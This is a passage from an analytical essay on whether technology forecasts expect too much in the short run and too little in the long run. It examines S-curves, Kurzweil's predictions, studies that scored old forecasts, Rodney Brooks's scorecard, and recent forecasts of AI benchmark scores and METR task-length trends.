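Growth that has a limit often follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The standard formula is the logistic curve,

y(t) = C / (1 + (C/y₀ − 1) × e^(−kt)),

where C is the ceiling, y₀ is the starting level and k is the initial growth rate. While y is far below C, the curve is almost exactly exponential, which makes the ceiling hard to see in advance. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every year.

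| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 114 | 126 | 128 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 13 | 891 | 4,503 | 8,192 |
| 16 | 985 | 8,676 | 65,536 |

After seven years, the three quantities differ by about 12% at most. Random shocks to costs are often about that large, so a forecaster could not tell from the data whether the ceiling was 1,000, 10,000 or infinite. Nine years later, the largest quantity is about 67 times the smallest.

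Suppose a technology follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, and two people make forecasts in year seven. One extends the latest yearly growth rate and predicts about 34,000 for year sixteen, while the other draws a straight line and predicts about 740. The actual value is 985. The straight line is too low for more than a decade, then becomes too high in about year twenty, when it passes the ceiling. Straight-line thinking about an S-curve can therefore produce Kurzweil's two errors in reverse order.

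A century before Kurzweil's essay, the American historian Henry Adams made the mistake of assuming that an exponential trend would continue. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that Adams noticed coal extraction kept doubling, proposed a "Law of Acceleration", and extended it to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. People now use far more coal than they did in 1909, but its growth does not look infinite.

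The physicist Theodore Modis made the same objection to Kurzweil in a 2006 article, "The Singularity Myth". Modis had compiled a list of milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology, which Kurzweil used as evidence of accelerating change. Modis argued that natural growth follows S-curves and that an exponential is only the early part of one. In 2002 he had fitted both kinds of curve to the milestones and concluded that the rate of change might already be near its peak. Because the choice of milestones is subjective and early data fit both curves, the milestones can't establish that a slowdown is coming or rule one out.

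### Trends that stopped

Aircraft speed is a well-known example of a trend that levelled off. The Wright brothers flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, and in 1976 an American spy plane, the SR-71, set a record of 2,193 miles an hour that no jet has beaten. Airliners stopped getting faster earlier. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised about as fast as today's airliners.

In the 1960s, American officials expected a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Only fourteen Concordes flew in airline service. Engineers knew how to build faster planes, but drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, fuel is expensive, and governments restricted flights over land because of sonic booms. Manufacturers improved fuel economy and safety instead. Forecasters in 1965 were right to expect better aircraft but much too optimistic if they expected faster ones.

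Nuclear power became more expensive while solar power became cheaper, although the two started at almost the same time. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. By 2013, after inflation, a watt of solar capacity cost about 1/2,330 of its 1956 price, whereas the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States had doubled or tripled. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Britain's Hinkley Point C nuclear power station was due to open in 2023 and is still under construction.

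The growth of nuclear generation slowed too. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* reports that nuclear power had helped to reduce fossil fuels to 91% of the world's energy supply by 1986, when the Chernobyl disaster ended nuclear power's growth. Chernobyl can't be the only cause, because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s. Anyone who had extended the production trend from 1980 would have expected far more nuclear power than there is.

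Some features of a technology help to predict whether its costs will rise or fall. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method where experts rate how complex a design is and how much each project has to customise it, instead of guessing its future cost. When researchers tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs. Factories make millions of nearly identical solar panels, but a nuclear power station is a huge construction project that engineers often have to adapt to its site and to new safety rules.

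A trend can also slow because one part of the cost does not fall. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and the price of coal has shown no long-term fall in 150 years. Even if power stations were free, that 40% would remain, much as an unimproved step limits how much a process can speed up under Amdahl's law. Solar power has a milder version of the problem, because the costs of land, wiring and installation fall more slowly than the cost of panels.

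### One paradigm after another

Kurzweil agreed that individual technologies follow S-curves, and in 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019. But he argued that when one approach, or "paradigm", reaches its limit, another takes over and overall growth stays exponential. Computing had gone through five paradigms: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes.

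Engineers' ability to change designs is one answer to the objection that every exponential must run out of resources. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run short of food, but engineers who run out of room on a flat chip can look for a different design. This is Gwern's argument about parallel routes to a goal, applied repeatedly. Kurzweil accepted that physics sets a final limit on computing, but thought it was more than a century away.

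His date for the end of Moore's law is hard to judge. He expected transistor features to be only a few atoms wide by 2019. The industry began mass-producing chips with a "2-nanometre" process in 2025, but that is a marketing name, and neighbouring transistor gates on these chips are still more than 40 nanometres apart. Nvidia's leading AI chip had 54 billion transistors in 2020 and 208 billion in 2024, which is almost two doublings in four years. But the 2024 chip is made of two pieces of silicon joined together. If we count only one piece, the number doubled once, which is half the old speed of Moore's law.

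Part of the trend had stopped well before 2019. In 2001 Kurzweil expected circuits to run faster as they shrank, but these speed gains largely ended in the mid-2000s because chips became too hot. Designers responded by putting many processors on a chip to work in parallel. Manufacturers now stack memory in hundreds of layers, but processors remain mostly flat and nanotube circuits are still confined to the laboratory. Computing kept improving without the successor that Kurzweil thought obvious.

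His prediction about price was clearer. He wrote that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity. By his formula, $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations a second in 2000, so the prediction required 23 doublings in 23 years. In late 2022 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 graphics card for $1,599, or about $940 in 2000 dollars. It performs about 83 trillion ordinary calculations a second, or about 660 trillion at the low precision that suits neural networks.

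| Forecast from 2000 | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Compared with the RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, to 2022 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 2,000 to 16,000 times too low |
| Kurzweil, for 2023 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 30 to 240 times too high |

The comparison favours Kurzweil slightly, because a graphics card needs a computer around it. Even so, his long-range forecast was much too optimistic. Computing doubled 15 to 18 times in 22 years, or once every 15 to 18 months. He had expected the doubling time to keep shrinking from one year, but it grew longer. He was right that exponential growth would continue for decades, though, and a linear forecast would have been too low by far more than his was too high.

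### Whether the reply can fail

Kurzweil's general argument is much harder to refute than his dates for computing, one of which turned out wrong. If growth continues, a defender can say that a new paradigm has taken over, and can count parallel processors as that paradigm even though Kurzweil expected a different one. If growth stops, the defender can say that the next paradigm is late. If growth never resumes, the defender can choose another measure, such as the fuel economy of aircraft instead of their speed.

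Waiting for a late paradigm is sometimes justified. Space launches began in 1957, but *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that their costs began to fall faster with experience only around 2010. A forecaster who concluded in 2005 that the trend had ended would have been too pessimistic. But a long pause matters to anyone who needs a forecast for a particular year, even if growth eventually resumes.

Computing is also a favourable example. In 1960 an observer could have told the same story about aircraft, in which jets had replaced propellers and rockets were about to replace jets. The rocket-powered X-15 did reach 4,520 miles an hour in 1967, but airlines never adopted rocket aircraft. Kurzweil wrote that his law "applies to all of technology", and in that form aircraft speed and nuclear costs are evidence against it. He also wrote that one can measure it most precisely in information technologies.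 A defender can exclude the counterexamples by limiting the law to information technologies, but then can't use it to forecast the cost of a power station.

To make the argument testable, a forecaster would have to specify in advance the quantity, its doubling time and the longest acceptable pause. For example, someone might predict that computing per dollar will double at least once in every five-year period until 2050. A single period without a doubling would refute the prediction, even if engineers were working on new designs at the time.

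## What scored forecasts show

Kurzweil's claim is about sincere forecasts, and several researchers have collected old ones and checked what happened. Most of them wanted to know how often forecasts come true. It is much harder to tell from their data whether forecasts expect too much at short horizons and too little at long ones.

### Accuracy and direction

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) scored about 300 forecasts that each named a year for an event. It counted a forecast as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon, so a five-year forecast could be off by eighteen months and a twenty-year forecast by six years. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% of the forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years,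 and 14% at longer ones. The drop is striking because the rule allows more years of error at longer horizons.

These success rates don't separate forecasts that were too early from forecasts that were too late, so they don't show whether forecasters expect too much or too little. The long-range rate would be 14% whether the failed forecasts all predicted events too early, including events that never happened, or all predicted them too late.

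Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait for an event as to underestimate it. But this result combines forecasts of all ranges. Suppose 70 out of 100 short-range forecasts are too optimistic, 70 out of 100 long-range forecasts are too pessimistic, and the rest err the other way. Kurzweil would be right, yet the 200 forecasts together would split evenly. An even split is therefore evidence only against the view that forecasters always exaggerate.

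The Tauri Group, the firm behind the study, repeated it on a larger scale in 2012 for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055. Short-range forecasts were again more accurate, and extrapolations of numerical trends did better than opinions. More than half of the forecasts went unscored because they were too vague or the analysts didn't verify them. The remaining forecasts may not be typical, since it is usually easier to date an event that happened than to establish that one never did.

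### Forecasts of ten years or more

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) provides the most detailed evidence on long horizons. Mullins was one of Fye's co-authors, and Open Philanthropy commissioned the study. It used forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from sixteen documents published between 1964 and 2000, such as *The Limits to Growth* and two NASA studies. Researchers validated 435 forecasts by establishing whether the event had happened and, where possible, when. Only 128 were about technology. The others were about population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources.

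At each horizon, about a third of the forecasts succeeded: 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. But longer forecasts were easier to get right by chance, because Mullins used the same 30% rule, which allows a larger error in years as the horizon grows. In Mullins's model of random guessing, a guess has a 12% chance of success at ten years and 32% at thirty. The forecasters therefore did far better than chance at ten years but only slightly better at the longest horizons.

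Mullins measured direction by subtracting the predicted year from the year the event happened. This table leaves out two very small groups and twelve forecasts that Mullins excluded because they missed by more than 23 years.

| Method | Forecasts | Forecasts with a date error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking experts | 58 | 19 | 6.3 years too pessimistic |
| Scenarios | 128 | 64 | 0.8 years too pessimistic |
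| Models | 107 | 63 | 1.4 years too pessimistic |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 25 | 0.4 years too pessimistic |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 52 | 0.6 years too optimistic |

Mullins plotted the errors against the forecast horizon and found them spread fairly evenly on both sides of zero, with no trend. Mullins concluded that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the second half of Kurzweil's claim, because if it were true, forecasters would have been mostly too pessimistic at these horizons.

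The experts seem to be an exception. The events they predicted that did happen came an average of 6.3 years sooner than they expected. That average is based on only nineteen forecasts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between one year and eleven. We can also learn little from it about experts in general, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts that Mullins validated came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study. The 0.6 years of optimism in forecasts from quantitative trends is too small to distinguish from zero.

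### Events that never happened

Mullins's averages leave out the most optimistic forecasts, those of events that still haven't happened, because nobody can calculate how late those events are.

Of the experts' 58 forecasts, 39 have no recorded date error. Some of these may have predicted that a situation would continue, since Mullins's team did not look for a date when such forecasts failed. But most were probably about events that had not happened by 2018, when Mullins reported. If the 39 events turned out to be just over three years late on average, the average error for all 58 forecasts would be zero. An event expected in 2000 that had still not happened by 2018 was already eighteen years late. Most of the experts' forecasts may therefore have been too optimistic, even though those with a recorded date error were too pessimistic on average.

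The same problem affects the whole collection. The 236 forecasts with a date error were about one year too pessimistic on average. If the other 187 were fifteen months too optimistic on average, the average error across all 423 would be close to zero.

Forecasts with longer horizons have more room for pessimistic errors. If a 1964 forecast predicted an event for 2000 and the event happened soon after the forecast, the error was almost 36 years. But someone scoring that forecast in 2018 could record an optimistic error of at most 18 years. For a 1964 forecast about 1974, the limits are 10 years for a pessimistic error and 44 for an optimistic one.

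These limits can produce Kurzweil's pattern even when forecasters know nothing. Suppose that a researcher scores forecasts S years after people made them, counts only events that have happened by then, and finds that these events fell evenly across the whole period. If the forecasters picked their dates at random, forecasts with a horizon of h years will have an average error of

S/2 − h,

where a positive error means that the event came later than forecast. The table shows the result for forecasts that are 40 years old.

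| Horizon | Average error of a random guess |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 15 years too optimistic |
| 10 years | 10 years too optimistic |
| 20 years | none |
| 30 years | 10 years too pessimistic |

An event is more likely to come after a random guess near the start of the period and before a random guess near the end. This happens even without omitted steps or exponential growth. Real forecasters do better than random guessing, so the effect on their errors should be weaker. Still, a researcher who finds Kurzweil's pattern in a list of dates needs to rule out this explanation before accepting his.

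The twelve forecasts that Mullins excluded were mostly pessimistic. In nine of them, the event happened 27 to 42 years before the predicted date. Including all twelve would raise the average pessimism from about 1.0 years to 1.8. But in five of the nine, the event had happened before the forecast, which suggests that the scorers misunderstood what was being predicted. The RAND experts predicted, for example, that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984. Mullins's team matched this to the bazooka, which dates from 1942, but the experts surely knew about bazookas and must have meant something else.

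Mullins also treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, though many were not. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives examples. A 1975 forecast described which antennas would make up deep-space communication stations in 1985. The description was correct, but Mullins recorded an error of thirteen years because it had already been correct in 1972. A 1978 forecast predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990. It was close to the true figure of 58.5%, but Mullins counted it as a failure because the share had reached 55% in 1985.

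Scoring forecasts this way can make them look more pessimistic than they were, because anything already true when the forecast was made appears to have happened early. It can also hide errors. Forecasts that something would not change often received an error of zero years, although they gave no date, and these zeros make the results look more balanced. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. Mullins's data are therefore weak evidence against long-range pessimism, and they can't be used to test whether forecasts expect too much soon, because the shortest horizon was ten years.

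### Technologies expected by 2000 and 2020

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reported that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication proved correct, but fewer than about half did in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to computers getting steadily better and cheaper, a trend people could already see in 1967.

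The failures count against the second half of Kurzweil's claim. For each innovation on the list that had not appeared by 2000, Kahn and Wiener expected too much over 33 years. However, a list of innovations expected by a certain date can hardly show the opposite error. If an innovation they expected sometime by 2000 arrived in 1970, the forecast counts as correct even though it was much too pessimistic about the timing.

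Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, applied a similar test to forecasts of military technology. They took 81 statements about the year 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if any developed country had built and tested a complete system, a company offered one for sale, or somebody was using one, even experimentally.

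The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti point out that this is far above the 14% that Fye found for long horizons, but the two tests measure different things. Suppose an author in 1996 expected a weapon by 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success. Fye would count it as a failure, because the weapon did not appear between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti also asked only whether a technology existed, not whether many people used it.

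Like Albright, they found that forecasts about information did best. Statements about sensors, computing and communication scored 0.87 on average, and statements about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. Underestimating exponential growth would probably cause the largest errors in computing, where growth has been fastest, but the scoring rule counts technologies that arrive early as successes. The high scores could therefore mean that forecasters understood the trend, as Albright suggests, or that they underestimated it.

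Other scoring choices also affect the results. When an author wrote that a technology was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti rewrote this as a plain statement that it would be available, which made cautious authors look too optimistic whenever it did not appear. They scored the statements about two years before 2020, so they may have missed a few technologies that appeared after that. They also report that 89% of the statements pointed to a promising area of research, whether or not the technology existed. This measure ignores timing, so a forecast could be thirty years too early and still count as correct.

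A few of the 81 statements could have underestimated progress. One author, for example, predicted that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available on vehicles or aircraft. But the study did not count technologies that nobody had predicted. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that this is a serious limitation, since an army that fails to foresee an enemy's weapon can be worse off than one that plans for a weapon that never comes.

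### Kurzweil's own predictions

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions about 2009, most of them from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning they were off by only a year or two. Together these make up 86%, a figure his admirers often repeat.

Outsiders have given him much lower marks. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, asked volunteers to judge the book's statements about 2009, and they rated a little over 40% true or mostly true. Volunteers later rated only about a quarter of its statements about 2019 true or mostly true. The programmer Dan Luu traced the 86% in one popular article to a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia. He scored that list himself and judged 7% of the predictions correct.

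These figures don't all cover the same predictions, which partly explains why they differ. Judges can also read a loosely worded prediction generously or strictly. Kurzweil had an obvious interest in being generous, and Luu, who has a low opinion of Kurzweil's methods, may have been strict. The volunteers had less at stake, so their results are probably the best guide.

In most of his misses, Kurzweil expected something too soon, as the theory of omitted steps predicts. He wrote in 1999 that by 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translated speech and would dictate most of their text. Translating phones did become common, but several years late. Dictation software now works well, yet most people still type. Kurzweil may have left out engineering steps in his forecast about translation, but in his forecast about dictation he misjudged what people would prefer, and no list of engineering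 steps would have corrected that.

The direction of these misses is weak evidence, however, because almost any prediction that something will exist by a certain year can fail only by being too optimistic. Kurzweil's lower accuracy at twenty years than at ten is more informative. A fixed delay matters less over a longer horizon, so the decline suggests that he also misjudged how fast technology was improving.

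Luu similarly argues that Kurzweil assumed exponential or even faster growth in nearly every field, and chose or rounded his numbers to fit. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), for example, Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. According to Luu, it was rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and had grown roughly linearly or more slowly since 1950. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his date for gains of more than a year every year to 2029, eighteen years later than he first predicted.

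Kurzweil made the opposite mistake to straight-line thinking, because he expected exponential growth from something that was growing in a straight line. His record can't show whether people who ignore exponential growth expect too little, since he doesn't ignore it. It does fit the lag model, in which a forecaster who expects exponential growth but overlooks a delay is too optimistic at every horizon.

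### Other futurists

Luu wanted to find out which prediction methods work over ten to fifty years, so he reviewed people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Many of their predictions were too vague to score or concerned dates that had not yet arrived. Of the predictions he could score, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right and the business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10% right. The author Alvin Toffler was often too vague, but Luu found that he tended to declare a trend important just before it stopped.

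These people looked far ahead and mostly expected too much, the opposite of what should happen over long horizons if Kurzweil is right. But the list favours people who expect dramatic change, because a writer who predicts that kitchens will look much the same in thirty years is unlikely to become a well-known futurist, even if the prediction is correct.

Luu also looked at people whose predictions he remembered as good, though he warns that choosing them from memory may have biased the comparison. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got 50% right. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bold predictions. Caplan's success shows that one can profit from other people's overconfidence, but he chose his bets, and he would presumably have lost some if he had bet against every prediction of rapid change.

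### Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote the essay that illustrates Amara's law with GPS, tried to avoid such problems. In January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. For some events he gave the latest year he expected them to happen, for others the earliest, and for a few both. He marked the least likely events as not happening in his lifetime, meaning before 2050.

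Many readers thought Brooks was very pessimistic. Eight years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic". He had expected, for example, that space companies would fly tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. Virgin Galactic stopped flying in 2024 to build new vehicles, and in January 2026 Blue Origin paused its tourist flights for two years to work on landing people on the Moon. Brooks's experience supports the first half of Kurzweil's claim, since even a forecaster who was trying to resist hype expected some things too soon.

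But his scoring makes optimism hard to detect. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2027 is correct if it happens in 2027, in 2060 or never. Brooks predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. In 2025 their share was below 8.5%, so he was right, but he now thinks that even 2027 was "probably wildly optimistic". Brooks (2019) anticipated this problem in his first review. He marked predictions that were too optimistic in blue, and said he might later use a paler blue for events that were years overdue.

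Brooks also has to decide what counts as the event he forecast. In 2018 he wrote that before 2032 no major US city would have a driverless taxi service, even within a limited area, that let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points. Many passengers would say Waymo already offers one, which would make his forecast too pessimistic by years. Brooks disagrees because Waymo's staff can give the cars instructions remotely. He wrote in January 2019 that a driverless service must not have a human operating the car remotely, so he is not changing the rules after the fact. But people could still disagree about whether giving a car occasional instructions amounts to operating it.

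In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks decided seven predictions early in mid-2026 and left nineteen open. One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large US cities before 2028. He agreed to count services like Waymo's as driverless taxis for this prediction because he was confident they would not reach 50 cities in time. If he had used the same relaxed definition for his prediction about 2032, he would probably have had to mark it too pessimistic.

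Brooks's largest underestimate was of how often SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would fly. It is missing from his tables because he made no prediction about it, but he writes that he did not foresee the growth. The rocket had flown 46 times in the eight years before he made his predictions. At that average pace, it would have flown 92 times by the start of 2026. It had flown 582 times, which means the total number of flights grew by 38% a year. We would expect errors like this if Kurzweil's claim is right, but they can easily go unrecorded because people seldom write down that something will not grow much.

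At the end of 2017, when Bitcoin cost about $13,000, he nearly predicted when its price would fall to $200, which would have been another pessimistic error. He left the prediction out because he knew little about the subject. That was sensible, but it also made his record look better than if he had predicted everything he had an opinion about.

### What a proper test would need

A proper test would ask the same people about the same technologies at several horizons. Otherwise, differences between subjects can look like differences between horizons. Forecasters have often been too pessimistic about clean energy (Wagenvoort 2026) and too optimistic about space tourism. A researcher who compared short-range forecasts of space tourism with long-range forecasts of solar power could therefore find Kurzweil's pattern even if the horizon made no difference. Short horizons need particular attention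 because the studies with the most information about the direction of forecast errors hardly cover them.

Forecasts of levels and forecasts of dates need separate scores. For levels, the best measure is the ratio of the forecast to the outcome, expressed in doublings, so that forecasts of half and twice the true amount count as equally wrong. For dates, researchers should include events that haven't happened yet and record each as late by at least the number of years since the forecast date. They can then calculate the median error as long as more than half of the events have happened. Medical researchers use similar methods when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

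People who score forecasts need to keep checking them after the deadline. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the following twelve months and grades them publicly. In 2023 it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It graded this as a miss a year later, but the prediction has since come true. Someone who counted only hits and misses could not distinguish a forecast that was slightly too early from one that would never come true.

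Forecasting questions should allow mistakes in both directions. In his long study of political and economic forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked, for example, whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. He also asked for probabilities, so that someone who gave an event a 30% chance was not simply wrong when it happened. By the scores that Open Philanthropy quotes, experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points over one or two years, and by about 16 over longer periods, mostly three to five years. Tetlock's study was not about technology, but researchers could ask similar questions about the cost of batteries or the number of robots in factories.

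Even good questions will not cover technologies that nobody thought to ask about. To find these, researchers could list the most important technologies of 2025 without looking at any forecasts, then search for what people had written about each of them in 2005. This list would introduce its own bias because it includes only successes, so researchers would also need a list of technologies that looked promising in 2005, including those that failed.

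The test would also need many forecasts, because the date errors in Mullins's data typically differed from their average by about eight years. With that much variation, a study would need about 60 independent forecasts at each horizon to have an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of three years, and about 540 to detect a bias of one year. It would need even more if some forecasts came from the same document, since those tend to have similar errors.

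## What forecasts about AI show

Recent forecasts about AI allow a fairer test of Kurzweil's claim than most older collections of forecasts. Many give a number, a date and a probability, and the outcomes are known within a few years. They also cover quantities as different as test scores and company revenue, so we can ask whether the direction of error depends on how far ahead people look or on what they are forecasting.

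### Test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four tests by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt gave the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

| Test | What a model has to do | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
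|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | solve problems from school mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something V2 | recognise actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust version | recognise pictures that somebody has altered to fool it | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best model in 2021 solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. Forecasters expected that share to nearly double in a year, but it rose more than sevenfold. One participant later pointed out that Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter, and thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but very probably not the MATH result. Yet over the same ten months, these forecasters expected too much progress on the altered pictures.

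Forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022. He later reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that his forecasts and those on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had been about right for June 2023. The forecasters had just seen how wrong the first forecasts were, which probably helped.

The largest test of this kind began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts between June and October of that year. Some were experts in AI or another relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with very good records in earlier tournaments. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what AI had achieved by mid-2025.

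| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A good forecaster could have missed any one of these outcomes through bad luck. The forecasts underestimated progress in all four cases, but the cases are not independent evidence because the same general advances in language models contributed to all of them. Experts did better than superforecasters on these questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Both groups made the opposite mistake on clean energy, expecting green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air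 than they did.

Under most versions of the claim, one to three years is the short term, so these results contradict the idea that forecasts expect too much soon, at least for test scores. The lag model may explain why. An AI system can get a high score without customers, factories or permits, because one laboratory can run the test and publish the result. There is almost no lag for forecasters to overlook, so those who underestimate growth will be too pessimistic from the start.

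Exponential growth bias is only one possible cause of that pessimism. In 2021 nobody had a long series of MATH scores to extrapolate. The available results came from two early language models, and researchers had not yet tried having a model write out its reasoning or taking the most common of many answers. Forecasters who judged the prospects by existing methods overlooked other ways to raise scores.

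Test scores are also a poor guide to the long term because they can't exceed 100%. A forecast of 90% for a distant year can be too low by at most ten points, but too high by as many as ninety. Long-range forecasts of scores on old tests might therefore look only slightly too low, even if the forecasters had badly underestimated how capable AI would become.

There is less evidence about longer horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, a panel of experts who answer new questions every month, but many of the questions are about 2030 or 2040 and can't be graded yet. The State of AI Report has a longer record, but its forecasts cover only the next year. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, its editors graded 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. A typical forecast says that something will happen within the year, so a miss usually means it was too optimistic, as with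 many of Kurzweil's predictions.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that has no ceiling. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have AI models attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve to each model's results,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a skilled person needs, and b describes how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. METR calls h the model's "time horizon", but it has nothing to do with how far ahead a forecast looks, and "task length" is a clearer name. A task length of five hours means that the model succeeds half the time at jobs that would take a person five hours. The model itself may finish much sooner.

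The longest tasks AI models could complete were about one hour long in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the length at up to 27 hours in November 2026 and estimated that it was doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days). Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave earlier doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

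| Method | Task length in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line at the current rate | 3 hours |
| Exponential growth, doubling every 210 days | 7.5 hours |
| METR's measurement | 27 hours |

Both forecasters are too pessimistic over twenty months. The exponential forecaster is about a year late, since the old trend would have reached 27 hours around the end of 2027. The straight-line forecaster would have to wait more than twenty years to reach that level. As with the costs of clean energy, understanding exponential growth was not enough, because the growth rate increased.

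Forecasters have erred in both directions. Early in 2025 Greenblatt thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a task length of eight hours by August. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two. In January 2026 the median forecast of Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who has since joined METR, was 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model then managed about five hours. Seven weeks later a new model reached about twelve, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative".

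By November, the forecast of 24 hours no longer looked bad. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the 27-hour figure is not exactly what Cotra was forecasting, but it falls well within the range of 15 to 40 hours that she gave in January. The figure she had reacted to had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A forecaster who scores a prediction too early can mistake noise in one measurement for an error in the forecast. Cotra also forecast in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during 2026. She writes in *Hurtling through 2026* that this forecast seemed to have failed by the summer, but that on a closer look the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

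Task lengths are uncertain even when METR measures them carefully. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), accounted for differences in how long people take. A systematic error as large as those differences would change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a figure of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the present speed, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to little more than four months of progress, so METR's data are better suited to forecasting dates than levels.

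The length of tasks AI can do may double steadily while their difficulty rises unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 models and compared this with how long the tasks took people. Among tasks that took people between two minutes and half an hour, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted to the earlier stretch would have given no reason to expect equally fast progress on longer tasks.

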